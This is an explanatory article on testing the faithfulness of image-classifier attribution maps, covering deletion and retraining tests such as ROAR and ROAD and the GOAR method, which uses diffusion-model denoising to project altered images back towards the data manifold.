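# Using diffusion models to project perturbed images back onto the data manifold in explanation evaluation

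## Why tests of explanations produce implausible images

Image classifiers output a label and a confidence but do not show which parts of the image produced them. Explanation methods try to identify those parts. Researchers test these methods by altering the parts that an explanation marks as important and recording how the model's output changes. The altered images often look unlike anything in the model's training data, which makes the change hard to interpret. One remedy is to pass each altered image through a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images, before measuring the change. This moves the altered image back towards plausible images.

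### Attribution maps and faithfulness

An attribution map scores how much each pixel of an image, or each feature of another kind of input, mattered to one prediction. It is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard classifier, also detected a cow. In their map for the label "cow", the high scores fell on the black sheep. The model recognised only the white animals as sheep, possibly because its training data contained few black sheep.

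Many methods produce such maps, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone using a map therefore needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning that the pixels with high scores are the ones the model's output depends on.

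An explanation can be faithful to the model without matching human judgement. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A faithful map would highlight the road, but a comparison with a human-drawn box around the car would count that as a mistake. The map also can't be checked against the features that are important to the model, because these are unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew them would have no need to estimate them. Most tests of faithfulness therefore change the image and observe the effect on the model's output.

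### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes pixels in the order of their attribution scores. In the version that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map for the predicted class and rank the pixels from highest to lowest score.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a constant value, such as black or grey.
3. Run the unchanged classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the original class.
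4. Repeat with a larger share of the pixels, and plot the probability against the share removed.

If the map is faithful, the probability should drop early, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test instead starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area counts as good.

The replacement value matters a great deal. A classifier may label an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues began insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they kept the constant value, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both tests remain in use. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, reports deletion and insertion scores averaged over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result depend less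 on any one replacement, but none of the three produces a realistic photograph.

### How an unchanged model reacts to damaged images

The deletion test is valid only if overwriting a pixel removes the information in it. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail with a classifier that separates black cats from white cats. Black fur is the important evidence for "black cat", so a faithful map ranks it highly. But setting those pixels to zero makes them black, which keeps the colour and may add more of it. The model's confidence can then rise, and the test would penalise a correct map.

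Damage can also lower the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the map. A photograph with half its area blacked out is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike any image in the training data, so training did not constrain the model's output for it. When the probability falls, the cause may be the missing feature or the blacked-out area itself.

An older experiment isolates the effect of the holes. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masked ImageNet photographs and tracked the scores of VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. They compared several attribution methods with a random ordering of the pixels, which contains no information about the model. Early in the test, random masking lowered the class score faster than Grad-CAM, a widely used method that produces smooth, compact regions. The gap closed as they masked more of the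 image. Methods with top-ranked pixels scattered across the image also did better than methods with connected regions.

Wang and Wang then combined the two orderings. They masked a random subset of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highly, so that the holes stayed in roughly the same area but became more isolated. The score fell faster than under either Grad-CAM or fully random masking, so both the location of the holes and their isolation contributed to the drop. VGG-16 is an old architecture, and newer models may tolerate scattered holes better. The result is therefore evidence that the confound exists, but little evidence of how large it is today.

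Insertion has a related bias. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) notes that the test's first image is already out-of-distribution, so the test favours whichever map returns the image to the distribution in the fewest steps. For deletion, the same study found that fills which remove information more effectively also push images out of the distribution sooner.

### The data manifold and off-manifold components

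An image with a million pixel values is a point in a space with a million dimensions, and almost all points in that space look like static. Realistic images occupy a thin region of it called the data manifold.

We can plot an image of two neighbouring grey pixels as a point, with the left pixel's value on the horizontal axis and the right pixel's value on the vertical axis. Values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so realistic images cluster along the diagonal line where the two values are equal. In this simplified example, that line is the data manifold.

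Blacking out the left pixel of the image (0.8, 0.8) gives (0, 0.8), which is well away from the diagonal. The change, (−0.8, 0), splits into two parts at right angles. One part, (−0.4, −0.4), runs along the diagonal and would turn the image into (0.4, 0.4), an ordinary darker patch. The other part, (−0.4, +0.4), is the off-manifold component. It is perpendicular to the diagonal and creates a contrast that realistic images lack. In real image space the manifold is curved and has many dimensions, so the split holds only locally, but the same reasoning applies. A blacked-out hole in a photograph changes the content and also breaks the usual relation between neighbouring pixels. Scattered holes break it in more places, which fits the results of Wang and Wang.

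Methods other than masking can also move an image off the manifold. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object on geometric grounds to removing pixels one at a time, and instead shift the whole image by subtracting its attribution map. If the map has an off-manifold component, the shifted image leaves the manifold too.

### Retraining tests

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with the strangeness of altered images by training a new model on them. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes an attribution map for every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average value of each colour channel. It trains a new model from random initial weights on the altered training set and measures accuracy on the altered test set. The researchers repeated the training five times at each level of removal and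 compared every attribution method with a random ranking.

The random ranking shows how much of the damage in a deletion test comes from unfamiliarity. A ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A model retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still in the images, but the original model could not use it in that form. Under ROAR, three common methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random ranking, although all three had seemed to work without retraining.

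The contrast is clearer on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative. A deliberately bad ranking put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall quite quickly as features were removed, as if the ranking had some merit. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

### Class information leakage

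Retraining can also distort the test, because the new model can learn from the alteration. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which the label depends on whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, so the test blacks out the left side for one class and the right side for the other. The retrained model can then predict the label from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues call this problem "class information leakage".

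They express it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right, the first term is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure, and the second is the class information in the mask. The last term is the class information the mask would add if the altered image were already known. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable value, the altered image reveals the mask completely, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's class information.

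Masks alone can reveal a lot about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without giving it any pixel values. With masks from one attribution method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the mask harder to detect. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little random noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values are found together by solving a system of linear equations. With this fill, rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important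 were. The authors concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. Their definition of ROAD uses the original model to score images, although Park and colleagues list it among the retraining tests.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) also evaluates explanations with a newly trained model, but trains it independently of the attribution maps. Eval-X trains a single proxy model on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked, regardless of the image's content, and uses that proxy to score every explanation. Because the random masks contain no clue to the label, the proxy cannot learn to predict the label from them. The paper tests Eval-X on L2X, a method that trains a pixel selector and a classifier together. With one selected pixel per handwritten digit, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, because the pixel's position encoded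 the answer. Under Eval-X, accuracy was 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits. However, independent random masking almost never produces a large connected hole, so images with such holes may still be outside the proxy's training distribution.

Even without leakage, the shape of the removed region can decide the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each picture in CUB-200, a dataset of bird species. Accuracy after retraining was 0.6195 when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 0.0533 when they formed one random rectangle. Neither mask was based on a model. Smoothing an attribution map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Retrained models lose more accuracy when a whole region is missing, whereas Wang and Wang found that scattered holes hurt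 an unchanged model most.

### Does behaviour off the manifold count?

Zhu and colleagues regard a model's output outside the data distribution as extrapolation. Training constrains a classifier only where there are data, so they consider it a mistake to judge an explanation of ordinary predictions by the model's output on images outside the distribution.

The opposing argument is that an explanation should describe the trained network as a function, which has a definite output for every array of pixels, realistic or not. Sarpong and Commey set out the mathematics behind the two positions. Many attribution methods need a value for "the prediction when only some features are present". Under the interventional definition, the method keeps those features, replaces the others with reference values and runs the model on the composite, even if the result is unrealistic. Under the conditional definition,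 it averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share those features. The two definitions agree only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels are not independent.

In the two-pixel sketch, suppose that the pixels in realistic images are always equal. Model L outputs the value of the left pixel, and model R outputs the value of the right. The two models agree on every image on the manifold, but on the implausible image (0, 0.8), L outputs 0 and R outputs 0.8. The conditional definition also credits the right pixel for L's prediction, because the right pixel's value reveals the left's, even though L never uses the right pixel. So there is a good reason to leave the manifold when the aim is to find out which inputs a function uses. The case for staying on it is much stronger when the aim is to find out what evidence in real photographs supports a label.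 The black-cat problem remains either way, since the interventional answer depends on the reference value.

Another response is to retrain the model on the altered images so that it adapts to them. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible criteria for this reason. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that the retrained model is no longer the one whose predictions the map was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. Song and colleagues' random rectangles weaken that inference, because they lower accuracy drastically without reflecting any model's reasoning. Stable accuracy is ambiguous too, because the original model may have used the removed pixels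 even if the remaining ones carry the same information.

If altered images were realistic, the original model could be used to evaluate explanations without holes affecting its output. But realism alone is not enough, because new content can add evidence for a class. *Back to the Baseline* also tried an inpainting model, which fills masked pixels with content that fits the rest of the image, and found that it did not resolve the conflict between removing information and staying in distribution. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes GOAR as one of the attempts to make evaluation more robust to out-of-distribution inputs. The paper's own method regenerates the input instead of retraining the model.

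## How denoising moves an image towards the data manifold

Diffusion models train on realistic images with added noise. Although they don't train on photographs with blacked-out regions, denoising such a photograph also removes much of what makes it implausible. This happens because of what the best possible denoiser computes.

### Adding noise and predicting it

The diffusion model in GOAR follows a design that Ho, Jain and Abbeel published in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white. A forward process turns an image x₀ into static over 1,000 small steps, each of which shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. A single formula gives the result after t steps:

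xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is an array of independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") is the product of (1 − β) over the steps so far, where β is the variance of the noise that one step adds. This product starts near 1 and falls almost to 0. Ho and colleagues increase β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

For most purposes, only the size of the noise relative to the image matters. Dividing the formula by √ᾱₜ gives x₀ + s·ε, with s = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ), so specifying the timestep t is equivalent to specifying the noise level s. On this schedule, timestep 160 corresponds to s ≈ 0.56 and timestep 500 to s ≈ 3.4, where the noise hides nearly everything except the broadest shapes. The formulas below use this rescaled form, with x as the noisy image.

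Training repeats one exercise many times. The procedure draws an image, a timestep and an array of noise, mixes them by the formula, and feeds the mixture to a neural network that outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. Subtracting the estimated noise, ε̂, gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

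At high noise levels this one-step estimate is blurry, so a sampler moves only part of the way towards it, lowers the noise level and runs the network again. In the DDIM sampler, the next image is a weighted average of the current image and the one-step estimate. If the noise level falls from s to s′, the current image has weight s′/s and the estimate has weight 1 − s′/s. DDIM always produces the same result from the same noisy image, unlike the original sampler of Ho and colleagues, which adds fresh noise after each step.

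### The best denoiser and the score

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one. Under a squared-error loss, the best single answer is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image. Tweedie's formula expresses this average in another way:

average of x₀ given x = x + s² · ∇ log pₛ(x)

Let pₛ be the probability density of noisy images at level s. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log pₛ, is called the score (unrelated to attribution scores) and points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. Tweedie's formula is older than diffusion models. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) credits Robbins with first reporting it, in 1956, and studies it as a correction for the common problem that the largest few of many noisy estimates are probably too large. The formula reduces them by an amount that depends on how all the estimates are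 distributed, and a denoiser corrects arrays of pixels in the same way.

Tweedie's formula follows from differentiating the density of noisy images. The density at x is a sum over clean images x₀, where each term is the probability of x₀ times a Gaussian density centred on x₀ with standard deviation s. The gradient of each term with respect to x is the term times (x₀ − x)/s². Summing these gradients and dividing by the total density gives the score. The division turns each term into the probability of x₀ given x, so the score equals (E[x₀ | x] − x)/s², where E[x₀ | x] is the average clean image given x. Solving for E[x₀ | x] gives the formula.

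So an ideal denoiser's correction always points in a direction that increases log density, and a small step in that direction reaches an image that is more likely under the distribution of noisy images at level s. The density of these noisy images is a blurred version of the density of clean images, and the blur disappears only as s goes to zero. This is another reason to lower the noise level gradually.

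Suppose a pixel's clean value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and its noisy value is 0.5. At noise level s = 0.56, the clean value is almost certainly +1, and the best estimate is 0.92. At s = 2, the two clean values are almost equally likely, and the best estimate is 0.12, a value that no clean pixel has. Starting at s = 2, the DDIM sampler also moves towards 0.12 at first, but as the noise level falls, the estimate shifts towards +1, and the run ends there.

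### Which changes survive denoising

If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, one can compute the effect of denoising exactly, as Wang and Vastola (2024) do in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*. Take the average image as the origin and look at one direction in image space, in which the data have variance V. Noise adds s², so noisy values have variance V + s², and their score is −x/(V + s²). Tweedie's formula then gives the one-step estimate:

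x − s² · x/(V + s²) = x · V/(V + s²)

The multiplier V/(V + s²) is the share of the variance that comes from the data. The denoiser therefore leaves a value almost unchanged where the data vary much more than the noise, and removes almost all of its deviation from the mean where the data hardly vary.

A deterministic sampler shrinks values less than a one-step estimate does. With very small steps, it follows the equation dx/ds = x · s/(V + s²) as the noise level s falls. The solutions are proportional to √(V + s²), so running the sampler from noise level s to zero multiplies x by √(V/(V + s²)). This reduces the variance of the noisy values from V + s² to V, the variance of the clean data. One-step estimates have too little spread because each is an average over possible clean values.

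For s = 0.56, the two multipliers come to:

| Variance of the data in this direction | Kept by the one-step estimate | Kept by the deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| V = 1 | 76% | 87% |
| V = 0.0001 | 0.03% | 1.8% |

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the original image is (0.6, 0.6) on the scale from −1 to 1, and blacking out the left pixel gives (−1, 0.6). This altered image is the sum of a point on the diagonal, (−0.2, −0.2), and an off-manifold component, (−0.8, +0.8). If the data have variance 1 along the diagonal and 0.0001 across it, and we ignore the random noise, the sampler returns about (−0.19, −0.16), an almost even grey patch. The contrast between the pixels has fallen from 1.6 to 0.03, but most of the darkening remains. An exact projection would have given (−0.2, −0.2).

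The random noise passes through the same multipliers. It leaves a deviation of about 0.01 across the diagonal, the same as in the data, and a random change of brightness along the diagonal with a standard deviation of 0.49, about half the natural spread. A single output is therefore realistic, but its brightness depends partly on the noise. In the Gaussian case the sampler is a linear map, so if the original and the altered image receive the same noise, both outputs shift by the same amount and the shift cancels in their difference.

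When V is zero, the data lie on a flat subspace, and the result holds for any distribution within it. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) splits the score for such data into two parts. The part perpendicular to the subspace is −v/h, where v is the displacement from the subspace and h is the variance of the noise. This part points straight back to the subspace, and by Tweedie's formula one denoising step removes the entire displacement.

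Real photographs are not Gaussian and their manifold is curved. Wang and Vastola measured how much this matters in three pre-trained diffusion models, one for CIFAR-10 and two for small pictures of human and animal faces. At noise levels above 1.08, a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the data explained more than 99% of the score that the networks had learned. At lower levels, including 0.56, a mixture of several Gaussians fitted better. At low noise, one Gaussian in the mixture tends to dominate near any given point, and the shrinkage formula then holds with that Gaussian's variances. V is therefore best read as the spread among images similar to this one. The percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for a real network.

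One weakness is that the multiplier depends only on the variance in a direction. Natural images vary most in their smooth, slowly varying components, so an implausible change made of smooth shading can overlap with high-variance directions and remain after denoising.

### Adding noise to an altered image

A blacked-out photograph contains no Gaussian noise, so a denoiser set to a noise level of zero would return it unchanged. The trick is to add noise first. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, used it to turn rough paintings into photorealistic pictures:

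1. Take an input image, such as a bedroom painted in a few coarse strokes of colour.
2. Choose an intermediate point in the forward process and add the noise that belongs to it.
3. Run the sampler from that point down to zero noise.

Adding noise to an unrealistic painting hides the unnatural detail of its brush strokes but leaves the layout and colours visible, and the sampler fills in new detail that fits both. The method needs no training beyond that of the diffusion model itself. Meng and colleagues wrote that the process "gradually projects" the painting to the manifold of natural images. Park and colleagues adopted it as the projection step in GOAR, replacing the random sampler with DDIM.

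Adding more noise before denoising makes the output more realistic but less like the input. Meng and colleagues measured both effects on pictures from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. As they started denoising from noisier versions of an input painting, the outputs became statistically closer to real photographs, while their squared distance from the painting grew. An input far from anything realistic, such as a plain white canvas, needs a lot of noise, so the output can retain little of it.

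They also proved that, with high probability, the squared distance between input and output is at most s²(C·s² + n) plus smaller terms, where n is the number of pixel values and C bounds the squared length of the score. This guarantee is weak because, at s = 0.56, the term s²n alone would allow a typical pixel value to move by 0.56, more than a quarter of the range from black to white.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applies diffusion models to adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to make a classifier fail. Its method, DiffPure, adds noise to the attacked image, denoises it and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The paper justifies this with a theorem about what happens when clean and altered images both go through the forward process, which adds the noise. As the noise increases, the Kullback–Leibler divergence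 between the two distributions, a measure of how different they are, falls steadily.

The two-pixel example shows why this favours realistic content. For a shift of length δ in a direction of variance V, the divergence between the shifted and original patches is δ²/(2(V + s²)). Shifting every realistic patch by (−0.8, +0.8), across the diagonal, gives a divergence of 6,400 without noise and about 2.0 at s = 0.56. Shifting every patch by the same distance along the diagonal gives 0.64 without noise and 0.49 at s = 0.56. Noise therefore reduces the divergence by a factor of over three thousand for the implausible shift, but by only about a quarter for the plausible one. The noise also makes the altered image resemble the denoising network's training inputs, so the network's output is more trustworthy.

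Nothing in the theorem is specific to attacks. It holds equally for photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, whose distributions also merge if the noise continues long enough. Nie and colleagues accordingly warn that too much noise destroys the label, and a second theorem limits the distance between the purified image and the clean original. With high probability,

distance ≤ ‖a‖ + s · C₁ + γ · C₂

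where ‖a‖ is the size of the attack, C₁ and C₂ are constants and γ grows with the timestep. The last two terms rise with the noise. The first never shrinks, so the bound supports using little noise but doesn't prove that purification removes the attack.

The evidence that denoising removes perturbations is experimental. Under a standard suite of attacks, DiffPure classified up to 5.44 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images correctly than the best classifiers trained on attacked images, and up to 7.68 points more on ImageNet. To do this, denoising had to remove much of the attack while preserving the features that decide the label. These results are only modest evidence that denoising can also remove the perturbations used to test explanations, because adversarial changes are often too small for a person to notice, whereas tests of explanations may black out half of a photograph.

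### How denoising differs from exact projection

The exact projection of an image onto the data manifold is the nearest point on it. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, worked out when a denoiser approximates this point. In an image with n pixel values, noise of level s has a length of about √n · s. If this length is within a constant factor of the true distance to the manifold, a good denoiser should miss the nearest point by no more than a fixed fraction of that distance. They show that DDIM then performs approximate gradient descent on the squared distance to the manifold, and that each reduction in noise sets the size of the next step.

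The argument for small noise depends on the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the manifold had 30 dimensions, about 1% of the squared length of random noise would lie along it and the rest would be perpendicular to it. The realistic image nearest to the noisy one would then be almost the original, so recovering the original and projecting would be nearly the same task. This holds only if the noise is shorter than the manifold's "reach", the distance within which every point has a single nearest neighbour on the manifold. At s = 0.56 the noise has a length of about 31, compared with 111 between an all-black and an all-white image. It seems doubtful that the manifold of photographs has such a long reach.

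The result also holds for very large noise, but for a less helpful reason. Far from all the data, any weighted average of the training images lies in roughly the right direction, and its error is small relative to the distance, so even a grey blur would satisfy the result. At intermediate noise levels, an image midway between two data points has no unique projection, and the ideal denoiser may return a mixture of the two. Permenter and Yuan did not see this problem in 10,000 DDIM runs on CIFAR-10, where the relative error of an ideal denoiser stayed small. But those runs followed the sampler's own trajectories, and a damaged photograph with added noise may not lie near them.

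*Enhancing Sample Generation of Diffusion Models using Noise Level Correction* (Abduweili, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies how the estimate of the clean image can fall outside the manifold when the stated noise level no longer matches the noisy image's distance from the manifold. Altering an image before adding noise creates this mismatch. Suppose a mask changes a quarter of the values in a CIFAR-10 image by 1 each, and the whole change leads off the manifold. The change has a length of about 28 and is nearly perpendicular to the noise, so together they put the image about 42 away from the manifold, while the setting s = 0.56 implies a distance of 31. Abduweili and colleagues add a small network that uses the noisy image to estimate the true distance and corrects the noise level at each step. This improved results in inpainting, deblurring and other image restoration tasks.

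Even a perfect denoiser with the right noise level doesn't return the nearest point on the manifold. *Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for Gaussian data on a flat subspace, the one-step estimate minimises the squared distance to the input plus s² times a penalty for lying far from the centre of the data. This penalty reduced the V = 1 direction to 76% in the table, and it vanishes only as s goes to zero. For data that fill a bounded convex region, the error is at most a constant times s, wherever the input lies. For curved manifolds, the bound is a constant times s·|log s|, and it holds only when the noise is low and the input is close to the manifold. All three results assume an exact denoiser.

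The penalty affects realistic images too. In the two-pixel example, the sampler turns the untouched original (0.6, 0.6) into about (0.52, 0.52), ignoring the random part. An exact projection would leave this image unchanged because it already lies on the manifold, and applying the projection a second time never changes the result. Each pass of the sampler, however, replaces part of a deviation in the V = 1 direction with fresh noise, so that 87% of the deviation remains after one pass, 76% after two and 26% after ten. After enough passes, the output is a random realistic image unrelated to the input.

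Content can also change abruptly. In the one-pixel example with clean values of −1 and +1, noise at level s = 0.56 pushes a pixel from +1 past zero in about 4% of cases, and the sampler then moves it to −1. At s = 2 this happens in 31% of cases. If the two values stood for two classes, the output in these cases would lie on the data manifold but belong to the wrong class.

The manifold here is the one the diffusion model has learned. Permenter and Yuan note that, with a finite training set, the ideal denoiser approximates projection onto the training images themselves. A network that matched it perfectly could only reproduce those images. Wang and Vastola found that the scores real networks learn differ considerably from the ideal ones at low noise, which they read as a sign of generalisation. The network's training therefore determines which images between and beyond the training examples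 count as realistic. A diffusion model trained on few black sheep would assign little variance to dark fleece, so its projection would tend to lighten the coat of a real black sheep, such as the one that Petsiuk and colleagues' classifier mistook for a cow.

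## Shifting an image along its attribution, projecting it and retraining

GOAR is a retraining test that subtracts each image's attribution map from the image, projects the result with a diffusion model and trains a new classifier on the projected images. Park and colleagues presented an early version at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. They designed GOAR in response to a geometric weakness of ROAR and ROAD, which overwrite whole pixels.

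### What overwriting whole pixels can hide

Overwriting a pixel moves an image parallel to one axis of image space. To find out what such moves can measure, Park and colleagues consider two images from different classes. They assume that a retrained classifier confuses the images only when they differ by no more than a small ε in every pixel. A single pixel with a larger difference is then enough to tell the classes apart, so accuracy falls only after the test has overwritten every such pixel.

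Suppose the images have three pixels and differ by (1, 2, ε). One attribution method outputs (1, 2, 0) for both images, which is almost exactly the difference between the classes. Another outputs (2, 1, 0), which gives the largest score to the wrong pixel. ROAR overwrites the top-ranked pixel with the same value in both images, so their difference there becomes zero, and then moves on to the next pixel:

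| Pixels overwritten | Difference left under (1, 2, 0) | Difference left under (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2, ε) | (1, 2, ε) |
| One | (1, 0, ε) | (0, 2, ε) |
| Two | (0, 0, ε) | (0, 0, ε) |

Under either method, a classifier can still separate the images after one removal but not after two. The methods therefore get the same score, although only one of them has the proportions right.

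The score also depends on the coordinate system. If the axes are rotated so that one points along the difference between the classes, that difference becomes about (2.24, 0, 0), and overwriting one coordinate merges the classes. Accuracy now falls after one removal instead of two, although the images and the attribution have not changed. Park and colleagues treat this as a theoretical problem and expect ties between unequal maps to be common in practice. They extend both objections to ROAD and Eval-X, though they checked only the simplest cases.

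How often such ties occur depends on how redundant the pixels are. Park and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset in which each sample has 64 values, with a mean of 1 in one class, a mean of −1 in the other and a variance of 0.3. One intact value is enough to classify about 97% of these samples correctly, so hardly any order of removal can lower accuracy before the very end. Photographs are less redundant. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment with random removal, accuracy after retraining fell while informative pixels remained, so ROAR can separate some maps on real images. But ROAR still uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

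### Subtracting the map

GOAR replaces an image x with x − v, where v is its attribution map. This changes every pixel in proportion to its score. The subtraction brings two classes together only if their maps point in opposite directions, as the gradients of a two-class linear model do when each map explains its own image's class. If images from both classes had the same map, as in the ROAR example, the subtraction would leave the difference between them unchanged.

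With opposite maps, the shift distinguishes the two methods that ROAR could not. Moving each image towards the other by half of (1, 2, 0) leaves a difference of (0, 0, ε), and the classes merge. If the images move along (2, 1, 0) instead, their difference at the closest point is (−0.6, 1.2, ε), which is 60% of its original length, and a retrained classifier can still tell them apart.

Subtraction also leaks class information in a new way. In the two-pixel example, realistic images have a standard deviation of 1 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it. Suppose the subtraction moves every image of one class by 0.1 across the diagonal and every image of the other class by 0.1 in the opposite direction. This puts the classes 20 standard deviations apart, whereas shifts of the same size along the diagonal would be hidden by natural differences in brightness. A retrained classifier can then predict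 the label from the contrast between the pixels, no matter how much of the original evidence the shift has destroyed.

Attribution maps for the same class often share a pattern. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a class is the same for every image, so subtracting it shifts every image in the class by the same pattern. The off-manifold component of that pattern is the easiest to detect, because realistic images contain almost nothing in those directions that could mask it.

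Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the size of this component in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from short codes, on handwritten digits, then used it to generate a new dataset of 1,024-pixel images from ten-value codes. Because the generator defines the manifold exactly, they could compute the tangent space at each image, which contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and remain realistic. On average, the part of the classifier's gradient inside the tangent space was 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient. The ratio was 0.40 for Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and about 0.1 for a random vector.

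If a gradient of length 1 has a component of length 0.31 in the tangent space, its off-manifold component has length 0.95. Subtracting the gradient from an image would therefore move the image mostly away from the manifold. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that, without projection, every attribution method scored worse than random vectors.

Projection removes most of the leaked pattern in the two-pixel example. At a noise level of 0.56, the deterministic sampler reduces the shift across the diagonal from 0.1 to 0.0018, while the added noise restores the natural spread of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the contrast would then be right about 57% of the time, close to chance. Projection preserves 87% of any shift along the diagonal.

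### The procedure

GOAR runs as follows:

1. Compute the attribution map v of every image with the original classifier.
2. Scale v to a chosen length, called the perturbation strength, and subtract it from the image.
3. Find the diffusion timestep whose noise level matches the average size of v per pixel value.
4. Add Gaussian noise worth a further 0.16T timesteps, where T is 1,000.
5. Denoise the image from the resulting timestep down to zero with the DDIM sampler, on a 25-step schedule.
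6. Train a new classifier on the projected images with their original labels.
7. Repeat this at other strengths, and count every sample that a retrained classifier has misclassified at any strength so far.

Scaling all maps to the same length makes methods with different units comparable, so the test compares only the directions of the maps. In step 3, "average size" means the root mean square, the length of v divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. Park and colleagues treat v as noise because attribution maps are often noisy. Treating it as noise also reduces the mismatch that arises when an image is further from the manifold than the noise level given to the denoiser implies.

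The 25 steps are 40 timesteps apart, so the extra noise adds four denoising steps. GOAR's code uses Hugging Face's Diffusers library. In the library's DDIM code (Hugging Face, 2023), the parameter eta controls how much fresh noise each step adds, and GOAR sets it to zero. By default, the same code limits every estimate of the clean image to the range from −1 to 1, so the final output cannot contain pixels darker than black, even if the subtraction produced some.

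### How much noise GOAR adds

Park and colleagues describe the added noise as slight. The default settings listed in Hugging Face's *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models (DDIM)* match the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, which gives a noise level of 0.56 at timestep 160. This is more than a quarter of the range from black to white and slightly more than the spread of pixel values in CIFAR-10 (about 0.5).

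The total rises with the perturbation strength, because step 3 starts from a later timestep when v is larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a shift of length 10 has an average size of 10/√3,072 ≈ 0.18 per value. The closest match is timestep 51, which rounds to 40 on the 25-step schedule. Adding 160 gives 200, where the noise level is 0.72. The last column below shows how much of a deviation the deterministic sampler keeps in a direction where the data have variance 1, under the Gaussian approximation:

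| Length of the shift | Average size per value | Matching timestep, rounded | Denoising starts at | Noise level | Deviation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0.56 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 40 | 200 | 0.72 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 120 | 280 | 1.12 | 67% |

Projection therefore removes more of the image's real content as the shift grows, even if the map is useless, so a falling accuracy curve alone doesn't show that a map is good. As a control, Park and colleagues include random vectors of the same length as the maps, so images shifted along them receive the same amount of noise. The gap between a method's curve and the random one is what is informative. Each curve's starting accuracy should also come from projected images, because even an unshifted image passes through noise of 0.56. Otherwise, the first drop in accuracy would include damage from the projection alone.

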